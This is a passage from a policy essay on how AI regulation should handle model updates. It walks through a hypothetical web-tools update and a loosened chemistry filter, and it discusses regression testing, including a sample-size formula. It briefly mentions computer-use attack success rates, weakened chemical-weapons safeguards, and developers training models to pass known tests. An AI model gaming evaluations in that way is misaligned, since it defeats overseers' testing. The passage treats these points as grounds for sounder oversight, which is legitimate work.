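The FDA's experience is another reason not to rely on a company's record. From 2017 to 2022 it ran a pilot with nine software companies to test whether it could assess a developer first and then review its products more lightly. It concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to put the idea into practice. Experienced makers of radiology software have also submitted deficient tests to the FDA. Audits of developers are therefore better as an addition to product tests than as a replacement.

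### Three updates in six months

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU code releases a large general-purpose model in January 2028, after a full assessment. By then the EU's duties for high-risk systems and New York's law should both apply. In February the developer trains the model further to make its writing clearer. In April the developer adds tools for browsing the web and running code. In June it loosens a filter that had blocked harmless chemistry questions. A retailer uses the model in its CV screener, which is a high-risk system.

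The FDA's plans cover only medical devices, so the table uses a similar but hypothetical plan for this model that lists only changes in writing style.

| Mechanism | February: clearer writing | April: new tools | June: looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, for the CV screener | Retest, then a new assessment if compliance changes in a way nobody planned for | New assessment likely if the screener uses the tools | Probably nothing, since CVs rarely trigger the filter |
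| California and New York | Report if the developer's own criteria require it | Report likely | Report if the developer's own criteria require it |
| Advance plan | Release after the listed tests | New review | New review |
| EU code | No new report if the safety case still holds | Full assessment and updated report before release | The same if the change materially weakens the safety case |
| Audit of the developer | Automated monitoring | Extra review | Monitoring, and an extra review if the change is major |

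The retailer has the harder task in February, because an update that improves the model's writing might also change how it ranks applicants. For example, the model might now give more credit to polished prose. The retailer should run the same CVs through both versions and compare the shortlists, including how different groups of applicants fare in each. It can do this only if the developer announces the update and keeps the January version available for a while.

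In April the work falls to the developer. The code requires it to evaluate the model with the tools switched on, as customers will use them. The developer could hardly claim that the model is similarly safe with regard to cyberattacks, so it also needs outside evaluators, unless a genuine search fails to find qualified ones. If the retailer leaves the tools disconnected, its screener can still do only what it did before. The same update can therefore require a full assessment of the model but no assessment of a system built on it.

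The June change loosened the chemistry filter, which weakens the model's safeguard against chemical weapons. A known difference in safeguards can disqualify the model from counting as similarly safe for that risk. This change is the easiest to underestimate because the model's abilities are the same, so its benchmark scores should not move. The developer should test whether the looser filter still blocks dangerous requests. It can probably keep the April results for harmful manipulation, which a chemistry filter does not affect.

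The April update moves the six-monthly report from July to October. An annual audit in January 2029 would cover all three changes, perhaps after the developer had withdrawn the model.

### Small changes with large effects

The February update gets the least scrutiny because all these mechanisms sort changes partly by how important they look beforehand. It could still do the most damage, since further training can alter a language model in ways its developer did not expect.

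*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The share of programming answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, it did better than the March version. A person copying the code would barely have noticed the change, but it would have broken a company's product if its software ran the answers automatically.

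Those models are old, but large regressions still happened in 2026. The update from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 improved some behaviours and made others much worse. A developer can't conclude that an updated system is safe based on the size of the change or a higher average score.

This objection is very damaging to any threshold based on what the developer did, such as how much it retrained the model. It does less damage to one based on how the model behaves, provided that somebody tests every release. Zhou recommends such regression tests, in which the tester puts the same cases to the old and new versions, though the paper does not measure how many faults they catch. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the change:

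n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the two versions, and n is the number of attempts against each. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are the same. Detecting the rise in successful computer-use attacks from 0.46% for Opus 4.7 to 7.14% for Opus 4.8 takes only about 125 attempts per version. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700. The formula is rough when failures are this rare, but automated testers can make either number of attempts between releases.

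But the tests detect regressions only in what they measure, and developers can train models to pass tests they already know. Anthropic's older browsing test, for example, had stopped detecting a weakness that new attacks exposed. A rule that names a particular benchmark may therefore become useless even while every developer complies with it. Requiring testers who don't work for the developer to try new attacks at fixed intervals should stay useful for longer.

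The same reasoning favours rules about outcomes over rules about design. If a rule prescribes a certain filter, an approval means little once the developer replaces the filter or the model behind it. However, a reviewer can check any version of the system against a limit on payments. CERRE likewise warns the EU against rigid criteria that could soon become outdated, although it would accept numerical thresholds where they make the law more predictable.

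Outcome rules require somebody to check the outcome again after each update, and some outcomes, such as fair hiring, take months to observe. The checking is easiest where ordinary software outside the model enforces the rule. For example, an inspector can compare payment software line by line before and after an update. If the code, its settings and the tools it controls are unchanged, the approval of the restriction it enforces still holds, even if the developer has replaced the model.
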